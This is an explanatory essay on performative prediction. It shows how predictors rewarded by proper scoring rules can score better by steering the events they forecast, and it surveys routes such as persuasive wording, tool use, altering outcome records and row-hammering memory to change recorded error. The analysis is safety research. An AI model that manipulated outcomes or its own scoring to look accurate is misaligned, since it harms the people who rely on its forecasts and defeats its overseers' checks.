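# Do Predictors Scored on Accuracy Have an Incentive to Manipulate the Events They Forecast?

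## What does it mean for a predictor to manipulate the event it forecasts?

People and machines that forecast events can sometimes also affect them, and a forecaster rewarded for accuracy may then have a reason to do so. Suppose the lenders to a financially weak company all trust the same forecasting system, and they ask it how likely the company is to fail within a week. If nobody had asked, the chance would have been about 30%. The system answers 90%, the lenders call in their loans, suppliers demand cash in advance, and the company runs out of money within the week. The forecast scores very well, but much of the risk came from publishing it. An answer of 5% might have reassured the lenders and kept the company in business, and that forecast would have scored well too.

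Social scientists knew of this problem long before anyone worried about it in computers. In *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, written at the RAND Corporation, Rochberg (1967) asked whether predictions of the future in effect manipulate it. Rochberg called a prediction "self-affecting" if people who could influence the event knew about the prediction and a plausible chain of causes led from those people to the event. Machine learning researchers now call forecasts that influence their own outcomes "performative" predictions. Neither term implies that the forecaster gains from the effect. Whether it can gain depends on how people score its forecasts.

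### Scoring rules and their hidden assumption

A *predictor* is a system or person that reports probabilities or answers about events and receives a score for them. The *outcome* is what happens afterward. In the company example, the outcome y is 1 if the company fails within the week and 0 if it survives. A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns the reported probability q and the outcome y into a score, where higher is better.

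The Brier score, written as a reward, is −(q − y)². A report of 90% scores −(0.9 − 1)² = −0.01 if the company fails, just short of the maximum of zero, and −0.81 if it survives. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the report gave to whatever happened. For the same report, it is ln 0.9, or about −0.11, if the company fails and ln 0.1, or about −2.30, if it survives. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that the negative of the logarithmic score is the loss that developers minimise when they train large language models to predict text.

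Both rules are *proper*, meaning that a predictor whose report does not affect the event gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. Suppose the predictor believes the company has a 70% chance of failing. Under the Brier score, a report of 70% scores −0.09 if the company fails and −0.49 if it survives, for an expected score of −0.21. Reporting either 90% or 50% lowers the expected score to −0.25.

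The computer scientist John McCarthy (1981) explained the purpose of such rules in a letter about his 1956 paper. Someone who pays a weatherman for advice wants a payment formula that makes the weatherman state his actual probabilities. A forecast of rain doesn't make it rain, and the case for honesty depends on the forecast not affecting the event. In the calculation above, the chance of failure stayed at 70% whatever the predictor reported. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, observe that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption and credit McCarthy's 1956 paper with stating it outright.

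Once lenders read the report q, the chance of failure becomes a function of it, f(q). The expected score then depends on q through both the scoring formula and f, so a less accurate report may earn a higher expected score because of how it changes the chance of failure. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses a model of this kind to show that even strictly proper rules, under which any dishonest report would ordinarily lower the expected score, fail to deter experts from manipulating the world.

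### Self-fulfilling, self-defeating and steered forecasts

It is tempting to call every forecast with consequences a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the phrase then covers cases with quite different incentives. A *self-fulfilling prediction*, strictly, is a report that equals the event's true probability once the report has had its effect, so that f(q) = q. Mathematicians call such a report a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example close to the failing company. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the resulting probability of a run is

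f(q) = q − 1.5 (q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

The product is zero when q is 10%, 60% or 90%, so a report of any of these values matches the chance of a run that follows it. Other reports don't match; after a report of 30%, for example, the chance of a run is about 25%. A reader who wants only accuracy would be satisfied with any of the three matching reports, but the depositors would much prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance.

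If readers' reactions vary continuously with the report, there must be at least one fixed point, a report that is still accurate after readers react to it. Rochberg quotes a similar claim from an earlier article, that correct public prediction is possible wherever correct private prediction is, provided that the quantities involved are bounded and depend continuously on one another. An accurate public forecaster therefore reports a fixed point even if it has no intention of manipulating the event, because any other report would be wrong.

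A *self-defeating prediction* makes itself wrong. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that prompts social distancing, which prevents the cases. In their stylised version, policy makers impose distancing whenever the forecast puts the chance of many cases above one half. Distancing always works, and without it cases soar, so a forecast of 80% leads to few cases, a forecast of 20% leads to many, and no forecast comes true. (The guarantee of a fixed point doesn't apply because the reaction jumps at one half.) Influence hurts the predictor here. The best Brier score it can get is −0.25, by reporting exactly 50%, even though an onlooker who knew the mechanism and saw the report could predict the outcome with certainty.

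*Steering* means changing the probability of the forecast event, or the probability that someone records it in a certain way, to raise the score. This can work because accurate forecasts score better on average when the outcome is nearly certain than when it is in doubt. For the bank, accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% both score better on average than one of 60%, and by the same margin under the Brier score. The predictor can therefore gain as much by making the bank likely to fail as by making it likely to survive. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe a similar choice for a trusted system that forecasts share prices. People buy when it forecasts a rise and sell when it forecasts a fall, so prices move as forecast.

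They add that steering can be dangerous even if it doesn't end at a fixed point, and that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or controlled by a hostile machine. This is speculation about an extremely capable system, but it is harder to dismiss the more modest point that an accuracy score doesn't account for what happens to people.

A predictor can often influence an event without improving its own score. Suppose that publishing a report of 70% raises the company's chance of failing from 30% to 70%. The predictor's expected Brier score is −0.21, the same as an honest report of 30% would have earned if nobody had read it. A national leader might also forecast prosperity in order to encourage it, a possibility that interested Rochberg. One might well call that manipulation, but the leader's motive is the economy itself, and nobody is scoring the forecast.

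### Oracles and tools

AI researchers came to the problem through a safety proposal. An AI that trades, writes and runs code, or controls machinery can do damage directly, so some of them considered building one that would only answer questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) called such a system an Oracle AI, examined methods of controlling it, and found considerable difficulties even with so narrow a design. One difficulty is that an answer alone can be enough to influence the outcome, as in the company example. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists two related difficulties. An oracle's responses might lead its users to ask easy and useless questions, and changes that simplify the world make questions about it easier to answer.

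In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, disputed an assumption behind much of this worry, that an advanced AI would be an agent, a system that acts to maximise some quantity. He thought the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had taken this for granted. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* offered Google Maps as the counterexample. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the user may follow or ignore. Karnofsky called this kind of system a "tool". Like an agent, it calculates which action would maximise some parameter, but it does so on a fixed set of data and then explains the result to a person instead of carrying the action out. Karnofsky concluded that a tool might misread a question but would have no reason to trick anyone. He also distinguished tools from the oracles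 then under discussion, which he saw as agents locked in a box.

In response to his argument, a commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a page that reprinted this part of the post, objected that the tool's prediction function still needs a definition of what it predicts. It might compute what follows if people carry out a certain action, or what follows if this very program prints a certain output, and calling the program a tool does not determine which.

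Two imaginary programs for the failing company illustrate the difficulty. The first estimates the chance of failure from the accounts and the loan book, as if no one would read the result, and prints 30%. The second estimates how the lenders would react to each answer it could print, works out the expected scores, and prints the answer with the highest. Both programs only print a number, but the second is steering the outcome because it compares answers by their effects. It still fits Karnofsky's recipe for a tool well enough, since it calculates which output maximises a parameter and then shows that output to a person. A route planner can show a route without driving it, but showing a public forecast is itself the act that influences the lenders, so the line between tool and agent gives no protection against this kind of steering.

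Some programs fall in between. A program might start from an estimate, work out how readers would react to it, correct it, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. With the bank's reaction function, this procedure moves a starting estimate of 30% down to 10% and one of 70% up to 90%. It ends at a confident and perhaps ruinous forecast without comparing two scores.

Karnofsky was right that a program can forecast without choosing its answers by their effects. But his confidence rested on software in which programmers could separate calculation from execution, and he thought most or all modern software was like that. Training a neural network produces a calculation that no programmer wrote, so developers have to find out whether it resembles the program that reads the accounts or the one that weighs the lenders' reactions.

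### Score, training and behaviour

The old dispute ran together three questions that can have different answers for the same predictor.

Whether steering would raise the score depends on the scoring rule, how people react to reports, and what else the predictor can do. In the bank example, steering would raise the score, and this would be true even if the newspaper had never bought a forecasting system.

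Training can reward steering only if the system's answers can affect the outcomes it is scored on. A developer might train the company-failure system only on companies from past decades. Each of those companies had failed or survived before the system produced any output, so the system could improve its score only by forecasting better. If the developer instead scores the system on next month's companies, after lenders have read its answers, an answer that pushes a company into bankruptcy can score higher than a careful forecast, and training will reinforce whatever produced that answer.

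Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, base a design on this. They want training never to reward or select a predictor for what its predictions bring about after release. Such a predictor could still forecast the effects of its own published answers, since those are facts about the world, but it should have no tendency to choose an answer for the sake of those effects. *AI Safety* (2026) contrasts the design with current frontier models, whose training does reward downstream effects. Bengio and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training favours outputs that get good ratings. This rewards an effect on the rater, though a much less drastic one than bankrupting a company.

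The training record alone may not settle whether a trained system will steer events. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical data, which contain no example of the oracle's own answer changing an outcome. A system that forecasts what will happen after its answer is given and one that forecasts what would have happened had the answer stayed hidden would both fit those data well. They would agree about every past bankruptcy but could disagree the first time lenders heard the forecast. A system might also be rewarded for steering and still never learn how, because the opportunities were rare or the connection was too hard to detect. Rubi and Johannes thought that a system that took no account of any of its effects was unlikely to arise by default, and they knew of no training method that would make it more likely. Bengio and colleagues later argued that the right training would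 make dangerous predictors very rare, though their proof depends on assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare such predictors are to begin with.

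## Why can steering an event score better than forecasting it?

Scoring rules create an incentive to steer because even a perfect forecaster scores better on some events than on others. Imagine two weather forecasters who always know the true chance of rain, which is 50% every day in the first one's town and 90% in the second's. Under the Brier score, the first averages −0.25 and the second −0.09, although neither could forecast any better.

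Boeken and colleagues split the Brier score in a way that shows where the difference comes from. If the event has probability p and the predictor reports q, the expected score is

−(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The first part is a penalty for error, which is zero when the report is honest. The second part is the variance of the outcome, which is largest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. No report can reduce the variance if p is fixed. A predictor that can move p can reduce it, and may score better overall by accepting some error in exchange for lower variance.

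### Two terms in the derivative

The same trade-off exists under other proper scoring rules. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest report of q, which for the Brier score is −q(1 − q). Oesterheld and colleagues start from a theorem by the statisticians Gneiting and Raftery. For any proper rule with a smooth G, the expected score of reporting q when the event has probability p is

G(q) + G′(q)(p − q),

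where G is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downward. For a given report q, this expression is a straight line in p that touches the graph of G at p = q. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so when p is fixed, no report can earn more than G(p), the score for honesty.

Now let the report influence the event, so that p = f(q). Differentiating the expected score with respect to q gives

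G″(q)(f(q) − q) + G′(q)f′(q).

The first term rewards honesty by pushing the report towards the event's true probability. It is positive when the report is below that probability and negative when it is above. The second term rewards steering the event. It multiplies f′(q), how much the event's probability changes as the report rises, by G′(q), how much the expected score rises as the event becomes more likely. For the Brier score, G′(q) is 2q − 1, which is positive when the report is above 50% and negative when it is below. If raising the report makes the event more likely, the second term therefore pushes reports above 50% higher and reports below 50% lower.

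At an honest fixed point, f(q) = q, so the first term is zero, but the second usually isn't. A slight exaggeration there barely lowers the score through inaccuracy, because the penalty grows with the square of the error, while the benefit of moving the event grows in proportion to the movement. So some exaggeration generally scores better than the honest report.

*Performative Prediction* (2023) makes a similar distinction for machine learning models in general. A model can lower its loss by fitting the current data, which the paper calls learning, or by shifting the data towards a distribution that allows a lower loss, which it calls steering. The derivative of the loss has a term for each. Some ways of updating a model follow both terms and others follow only the learning term, so training does not always produce the report with the best score. Bengio and colleagues accept, though, that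 choosing among versions of a model by their errors after release would create pressure to steer.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has a 40% chance of failing if a forecasting system puts the risk at zero, and every ten percentage points in the published forecast drive away enough lenders to add four points to the true risk. If the system publishes a forecast of q, the true risk is f(q) = 0.4 + 0.4q. The only honest report is two thirds, because only that forecast equals the risk it produces (0.4 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 2/3). Here are the expected Brier scores for that report and some others.

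| Report | True chance of failure after the report | Penalty for error | Penalty for uncertainty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.010 | 0.240 | −0.250 |
| 66.7% (honest) | 66.7% | 0 | 0.222 | −0.222 |
| 80% | 72% | 0.006 | 0.202 | −0.208 |
| 90% | 76% | 0.020 | 0.182 | −0.202 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.040 | 0.160 | −0.200 |

The derivative is 0.4 − 0.4q, which is positive for every report below 100%, so the score rises until the report reaches 100%. The system therefore scores best by telling lenders that failure is certain, even though one in five such companies will survive. This announcement raises the risk of failure to 80%, from 67% under an honest report. The system loses 0.04 to error but gains 0.062 from reduced uncertainty, so by being dishonest and influencing the outcome it scores higher than an honest system would.

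The logarithmic score gives a milder result because the penalty for reporting 100% is infinite if the event doesn't happen. The best report under this score is about 82%, which raises the true risk to about 73%.

### How general the problem is

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper scoring rule is immune to this problem. For every such rule, and every honest fixed point strictly between 0% and 100%, they constructed a reaction function f that has no other fixed point and under which some dishonest report scores better. In their construction, the event's probability always changes less than the report does, so the problem doesn't require a reaction that amplifies changes in the report.

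They also proved that if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions on the draw, there is zero probability that the best report is both honest and strictly between 0% and 100%. At such an optimum, honesty makes the derivative's first term zero, so the second must be zero too. This happens only if the event stops responding at exactly that point or if G′ is zero there (for the Brier score, at 50%), and an honest report would fall on such a point only by coincidence. The theorem leaves out reports of exactly 0% or 100%, which can be honest if the event really does become certain, and it sets no lower limit on the size of the dishonesty.

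Under the Brier score, setting the derivative of the expected score to zero shows that the gap between the best report and the true probability is f′(q)(q − ½). If a one-point change in the report never moves the event's probability by more than L points, the gap is at most L/2. In the company example, L is 0.4 and the gap is 0.2, the largest possible. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated straight-line reactions under the quadratic score, which is equivalent to Brier's. With two outcomes, the worst cases reached the bound for every L up to 0.5. With five outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the Euclidean distance between the reported and true sets of probabilities averaged 0.10, with a median of 0.076. Because the simulation drew these reactions at random rather than modeling them on real events, the averages show that large errors can be optimal, but not how common they would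 be in practice.

The gap depends on the ratio of G′ to G″, and Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, for two outcomes, exponential scoring rules can make this ratio as small as one likes. But these rules make the stakes very uneven. To hold the gap to one percentage point when L is 0.4, such a rule would have to penalize a small error near 67% roughly 800 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that any rule achieving this kind of accuracy has stakes that vary exponentially, and that with three or more outcomes no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

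Even where the exponential rule works, it makes forecasts honest without removing the incentive to steer the event. Its G increases with the forecast probability, so if several honest forecasts are available, the one that makes the event most likely scores highest. Lenders would get an accurate forecast of a failure that the forecast had helped to cause.

Fines for misreporting have a similar weakness. Chan added an expected fine from audits that grows with the distance between the report and the probability the event would have had without any influence. In the company example, a fine equal to the square of that distance lowers the best report from 100% to about 72%. Larger fines bring it closer to two thirds, but no finite fine brings it all the way, because small departures from honesty add almost nothing to the fine or to the penalty for error. To calculate the fine, an auditor would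 also need to know a good deal about the right answer already.

Boeken and colleagues propose a score without the uncertainty penalty. If a hundred similar companies all receive the same forecast, the share that fail gives an estimate of the true probability. The forecast is then scored on its distance from that probability, with a correction for sampling error. In the company example, the expected score becomes −(q − f(q))², and two thirds is again the best report. This result supports the explanation that rewarding certainty caused the problem. But the method needs repeated outcomes under the same forecast, so it can't be used for a one-off event.

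### When influence is weak, and when it is strong

Most forecasts barely affect what they describe. If the honest report stays at two thirds but the company's sensitivity falls to a quarter of its earlier value, then f(q) = 0.6 + 0.1q. The best report is now 68.75%, the true risk rises only from 66.7% to 66.9%, and the predictor gains about 0.00035, one sixty-fourth of its earlier gain. When influence is weak, the exaggeration shrinks roughly in proportion to it, while the gain and the effect on the event shrink with its square.

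A gain this small is also hard to detect. Someone comparing the average scores of the honest report and the best report would need nearly two million outcomes of each to see a difference of two standard errors, compared with about 1,500 at the original sensitivity. Some incentive remains as long as the forecast has any influence on the event, but for an ordinary forecast it may be far too small to matter.

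Stronger influence can make a manipulated forecast more accurate. If the sensitivity rises to 0.9 and the honest report stays at two thirds, the best report is 100%, as in the original example. But the company now fails 97% of the time, so the forecast is off by about three points instead of twenty. Oesterheld and colleagues found the same pattern in their two-outcome simulations, where the worst errors became smaller once the sensitivity passed 0.5. A record of accurate forecasts is therefore poor evidence that a predictor isn't steering, because the predictor that did more to bring down the company would also have the better record.

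### Ties and side effects

Steering may offer several outcomes that are equally predictable. The bank run described earlier is an example. No strictly proper rule ever makes the middle honest forecast, 60%, the best of the three, since Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the best-scoring fixed points always lie at the extremes, but the Brier score is indifferent between the other two, 10% and 90%. (A trader who has bet on a run would not be, since only a run pays.)

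The tie holds only if the predictor has to be accurate. If it may exaggerate, its best low report is about 3%, which leaves an 8% chance of a run and scores −0.078. A report of 100% creates a 94.6% chance of a run and scores −0.054, the best available score. The bank fails because its depositors happen to react slightly more predictably to alarm than to reassurance, and the score doesn't account for how much they would lose.

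Steering one event can also lower a predictor's scores on other questions. Suppose the extra risk to the company raises one supplier's chance of failing from 10% to 13%. Even an honest forecast for the supplier now scores about 0.023 less, which is slightly more than the 0.022 gained by steering the company. A predictor judged on its total score would therefore do better not to steer.

But side effects can also raise the predictor's score. If the supplier had been in worse shape, and its risk had gone from 80% to 83%, its outcome would have become easier to forecast and the predictor would have gained on both questions. An intervention improves the predictor's total score by more than the single-question calculation suggests if it settles many questions at once, and by less if it makes outcomes across a whole industry harder to forecast. I know of no general reason why these side effects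 should balance out.

A predictor that exaggerates can also lose people's trust. If lenders notice that a fifth of the companies it called certain to fail are still trading, they may stop reacting to its forecasts, and the predictor then loses the influence that made exaggeration worthwhile. Researchers have modeled this effect, according to *Performative Prediction*. Loss of trust offers less protection against a very influential predictor, because its exaggerations come close to being true.

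### Predictable for whose benefit?

A predictor scored on accuracy has an incentive to make events more predictable, which need not mean giving extreme forecasts. Chan considers an election in which a confident forecast leads the favourite's supporters to stay at home, making the result closer. If nobody published a forecast, the favourite would have a 90% chance of winning. In Chan's model, an honest public forecast, one that matches the favourite's chance after publication, is about 78%. But the predictor gets its best Brier score by reporting about 70%, which leaves the favourite with a true chance of 83%. The lower forecast keeps more of the favourite's supporters voting, so the result is easier to predict.

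Whether anyone is harmed depends on who wants the event to be predictable. *Performative Power* (2022) notes that a firm with enough influence over the people it makes predictions about can reduce its losses by steering them towards more predictable behaviour. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) observes that behaviour that makes people easy to classify may not be what benefits them most, although both sides can gain.

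Sometimes the person asking for a forecast wants the event to be predictable. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) studies workers who forecast their own behaviour and are rewarded under a proper scoring rule. In one example, a worker will photograph a location tomorrow. She prefers to go by day if it is sunny and at night if it rains. If it is cloudy she has no preference and might toss a coin. Tossing a coin would lower her expected reward, so she does better to decide in advance to go by day if it is cloudy, and to forecast accordingly. She still goes at night if it rains, because the reward is too small to outweigh her preference. The employer can plan around her, and she earns slightly more. She also has no reason to lie, because she controls the event through her actions and not through her forecast, so she can make it predictable and then report it truthfully.

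The same incentive does harm when the forecast guides a choice. Suppose a doctor asks a predictor how likely each of two treatments is to succeed, and picks the one with the higher forecast. The true chances are 50% and 25%, as in an example from Boeken and colleagues. If the predictor reports them honestly, the doctor picks the first treatment and the expected Brier score is −0.25. If the predictor lowers its forecast for the first treatment to 20% and still reports 25% for the second, the doctor picks the second and the expected score rises to about −0.19. The lie isn't penalized because nobody tries the first treatment, and the only forecast that can be checked is accurate.

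In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson describes this as a fundamental conflict of interest between a decision-maker and an adviser who optimises for accuracy. He proposes removing it by making several advisers compete for a fixed total score. With a single adviser scored by the Brier rule, the patient receives the treatment that works half as often, because its failure is easier to predict.

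## By what routes can a prediction change what happens?

The examples so far use a single reaction function, f, to represent everything that happens between a forecast and its outcome. Developers need to know which kinds of influence f includes, because a safeguard against one may do nothing about another. For example, hiding a forecast from a company's lenders is little help if the forecasting system can email them. A prediction can affect an outcome, or the record of it, by eight main routes, some of which work even if nobody reads the forecast.

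### People read the forecast and react

According to *Self-fulfilling prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit, whereas a rumour of insolvency brought down the bank in his parable. Rumours and forecasts affect a bank because people hear them, change their beliefs and move their money.

The size of the effect is roughly the product of how many of the relevant people the forecast reaches, how much it changes their minds, and how much their actions matter to the event. In the company example, every ten points in the forecast added four points to the true risk. If the forecast reached only a quarter of those lenders, ten points would add about one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) cites economic forecasts that influence market prices and election predictions that influence turnout.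 *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that a model's predictions are performative whenever they concern people. That is too broad, since a forecast about a stranger's marriage has no effect by this route while nobody else has read it.

Sealing a forecast until the event is over blocks this route, but it also stops people from using the forecast to prepare. Readers' own interests provide a weaker safeguard. Rubi and Johannes argue that self-fulfilling forecasts will tend to look good to their readers, because people who learn that an action will end badly can decide against it. This safeguard fails when each person does better by doing what the others do. Someone who hears that a share price will fall should still sell, even though the selling causes the fall. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, add that the safeguard gives a predictor a reason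 to look for futures that only seem good, and people judge the distant future badly.

### An institution or a program acts on it

Many forecasts are made to guide a decision, which then changes the outcome. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin discuss a model that estimates the risk of death for patients arriving at a hospital with pneumonia. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for others because hospitals had always sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors admitted only patients with a high predicted risk, they would send the patients with asthma home, and many of those low-risk forecasts would turn out wrong.

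An automated rule can turn a small change in a forecast into a large change in risk. Suppose a bank's software withdraws a company's credit whenever the forecast risk of failure exceeds 50%, and the company has a 30% chance of failing with the credit and an 80% chance without it. Raising the forecast from 50% to 51% adds 50 points to the risk, and the predictor doesn't need to persuade anyone. Forecasts of 30% and 80% would both be accurate, since each matches the risk that results from it. But the first has an expected Brier score of −0.21 and the second −0.16, where higher is better, so the predictor does best by forecasting 80% and triggering the withdrawal.

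Asking for a separate forecast for each possible decision removes part of the problem. The predictor would report 30% with credit and 80% without, and both forecasts would stay correct whatever the software did. Boeken and colleagues call an outcome "forecast-invariant" if its probability does not depend on the forecast once the action is known. The outcome is not forecast-invariant if suppliers also read the forecast and react to it. Even with separate forecasts, the predictor can still influence which action the bank takes, as in the example of the doctor choosing between two treatments.

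A system can have this kind of influence without issuing any forecast. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* describes a hypothetical case in which people secretly read a learning system's internal expectations about share prices and act on them. Prices often rise after the system expects a fall, but rarely fall after it expects a rise. The system learns from its surprises and gradually stops expecting falls, though nobody meant to reward it for influencing prices. The post advises against acting on such readings without letting the system know.

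### The wording of an answer persuades

A probability rounded to a whole percentage point can take only 101 values, whereas an open-ended answer selects facts, gives reasons and may suggest what to do. If a 7,000-word answer had only two suitable choices for each word, there would be 2^7000 versions of it. Most would affect readers in much the same way, but a system that searched among them would have many more chances to find one that changes the event. A predictor limited to a number can only alarm or reassure the lenders, while one that writes text can also tell them which lender is likely to leave first, and when.

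A blog post by Citrini Research, an investment research firm, illustrates how a long text might affect events. In February 2026 the firm published a fictional account of 2028, in which AI agents had replaced many white-collar workers and consumer spending had collapsed. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, reported that the post was 7,000 words long and that IBM's shares fell 13% the following Monday, while three software companies named in it each lost more than 9%. DePorre (2026), in *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*, called the post the primary reason for the selling, although the firm had clearly stated that it was not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that it may have been a partial cause. Investors were already nervous, so nobody can say how much of the fall the post caused.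 But the same little-known firm would probably not have had this effect by publishing a percentage.

Steering events through wording also avoids the accuracy penalty that limits steering through the reported number. In the earlier example, the false report of 100% raised the company's risk to 80% and lowered the system's accuracy score by 0.04. If the system had raised the risk to 80% through its choice of words and then reported 80%, it would have avoided that penalty, because a proper scoring rule penalizes a misreported probability but doesn't score the text around it. Explanations aren't scored either. The predictor proposed by Bengio and colleagues can return the intermediate statements behind a probability, which help a person check the answer but also give that person more text to be swayed by.

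*Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* describes how a system might come to choose words this way without being instructed to. Developers train it to fill in missing parts of data files, then put it in a setting where people respond to its output. If it compares possible answers by predicting what follows each one and estimating how plausible the whole sequence is, it will favor answers with predictable consequences. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, the same writer later came to see this as an ordinary reasoning error that further training would probably correct.

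Developers can mostly close this route by restricting the predictor to a short list of permitted answers. They can also have a simple program extract the probability and delete everything else, but then readers lose the reasons for the forecast.

### The predictor acts through tools

A predictor that can send messages, place trades or run code can change an event even if nobody trusts its forecasts. The company-failure system might email the suppliers a rumour of insolvency and then truthfully report that the risk is high. Its influence depends on its permissions, money and skill. If it controlled the event completely, it could get the best possible Brier score, zero, without misreporting a probability.

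Tools also allow a predictor to act after it has answered. Rubi and Johannes distinguish between a system that tries to make an accurate forecast given what it knows at the time and one that tries to be accurate in hindsight. The second would use any later opportunity to make its forecast come true. Here too, historical training data can't be used to distinguish them.

Removing the tools blocks the route. A predictor that needs information can search a stored copy of the web, which is safer than live search because even a search request sends data to someone else's computer. If people want the system to act, Bengio and colleagues would put that ability in separate code that developers can inspect. The code would use the predictor to estimate how much harm each action might cause, and block any action whose estimate is above a threshold. They accept that the combined system may be an agent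 even if the predictor is not.

### Someone changes the record and leaves the event alone

A predictor's score depends on the recorded outcome. Hubinger and colleagues borrow an example in which a predictor forecasts what a security camera will show. A thief who takes a diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera can keep the theft from affecting the predictor's score.

Something similar happened to a bet on the war in Ukraine in November 2025. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, used a map by the Institute for the Study of War, a research organization in Washington, to decide whether Russia had captured an intersection in the city of Myrnohrad. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the map briefly showed a Russian advance that had not happened, and that the advance disappeared after the bet paid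 out. NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* put the trading volume at more than $1.3 million and the returns at up to 33,000%. At that return, some winners had paid about 0.3 cents for each dollar they received, because traders considered the outcome almost impossible.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirmed that the edit was unauthorized but did not say who made it or why. The institute now marks the map as provisional while staff are editing it and as final once they finish. Settling bets only on final maps would have prevented this payout. Requiring a second, independent source would also help if someone corrupted the final map.

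A forecast might also influence the ruling on whether an event happened. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that the outcome of a large market on a peace deal in June 2026 depended on whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace. When the wording is ambiguous, a respected forecast of 95% might sway the people who make the ruling, even if it could never influence the negotiators. Precise definitions and judges who haven't seen the forecast would reduce that risk.

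### One answer changes the questions that follow

An answer can affect which questions people ask next. Suppose a false answer leads a bank to ask about ten companies that each have a 10% risk of failure, instead of ten that each have a 50% risk. Honest forecasts for the first group have a total expected Brier score of −0.9, compared with −2.5 for the second. The switch raises the predictor's expected score by 1.6, while the false answer can lower it by at most 1.

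Totals also make the number of questions matter. The Brier score is never above zero, so a predictor that maximized its total score would do best if people stopped asking. If the developer added one point for every answer, the best report on each question would stay the same, but the predictor would now benefit from as many questions as possible. Rubi and Johannes describe both cases, one as minimizing total inaccuracy and the other as maximizing total accuracy. Using the average score removes the interest in quantity but leaves the interest in easy questions. (A predictor might also influence whether a question is ever scored, which raises problems of its own.)

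Drawing up the questions in advance blocks this influence over what people ask, though an answer may still make a later event easier or harder to forecast. A more thorough solution is a "myopic" predictor, which chooses each answer only for its accuracy on that question. Rubi and Johannes thought ordinary training may well produce such a predictor if its answers don't affect later questions, but they knew of no way to guarantee this or test for it. Hubinger and colleagues saw a particular risk when people feed a model's answers back to it as input for the next step, because an early answer can then make all the later predictions easier.

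### The computation has physical side effects

Running a program uses electricity, produces heat and changes the charge in memory cells. A predictor asked to forecast its building's electricity use tonight could increase that use by computing for longer. These physical effects have a negligible influence on most events, but they could matter a great deal if they reached the computer that stores the predictor's score.

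*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* considers "row-hammering", in which a program accesses the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. A model that happened to do this in the right place could change its recorded error. Training by trial and error would strengthen this behaviour, because it changes the model, runs it again and keeps whatever lowers the recorded error. Backpropagation, the usual way of training neural networks, instead calculates how to change the model from the mathematical steps it is supposed to perform. Those steps don't include corrupting memory, so the post argues that backpropagation would be as likely to remove the behaviour as to improve it, even when it worked.

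This protects against a gradual build-up of the behaviour, but a commenter on the post thought a model might still plan real-world actions if the simplest model that fitted the data happened to do so. The post's writer replied that a model unable to make such plans would be simpler still and predict just as well. Neither had evidence from trained systems. Whichever of them is right, error-correcting memory, a fixed limit on computing time and a separate machine for scoring would make the route harder to use.

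### Other systems predict what the predictor will say

Suppose the forecast of the company's failure is locked away and nobody reads it. A hedge fund uses a copy of the forecasting system to work out what the forecast is. The copy produces 90%, so the fund sells the company's bonds, lenders become worried, and the company's risk of failure rises.

Hubinger and colleagues warn that hiding a model's output may therefore not be enough. If the model expects other AIs to predict its hidden answer and act on it, that answer still matters to its accuracy. How much this could change an event depends on how well the other AIs predict the answer and how much power they have. If a fund could only guess at the contents of the drawer, the hidden answer would not affect the company. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) starts from the idea that an AI system's past interactions leave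 clues to what it will do.

Part of the argument does not depend on controversial philosophy. To forecast the company accurately, the predictor must forecast the fund, and the fund's behaviour depends on what it expects the predictor to say. Rubi and Johannes describe two AI companies whose systems both forecast semiconductor prices. Each system's forecast assumes that nobody will see it but takes into account that people will see the other's. If either forecast is not self-fulfilling, the other system has an incentive to give a different one, so the two settle only at a fixed point. If the fund learned the predictor's habits from its published answers, each new answer also has an ordinary causal effect, because it changes what the fund expects next time.

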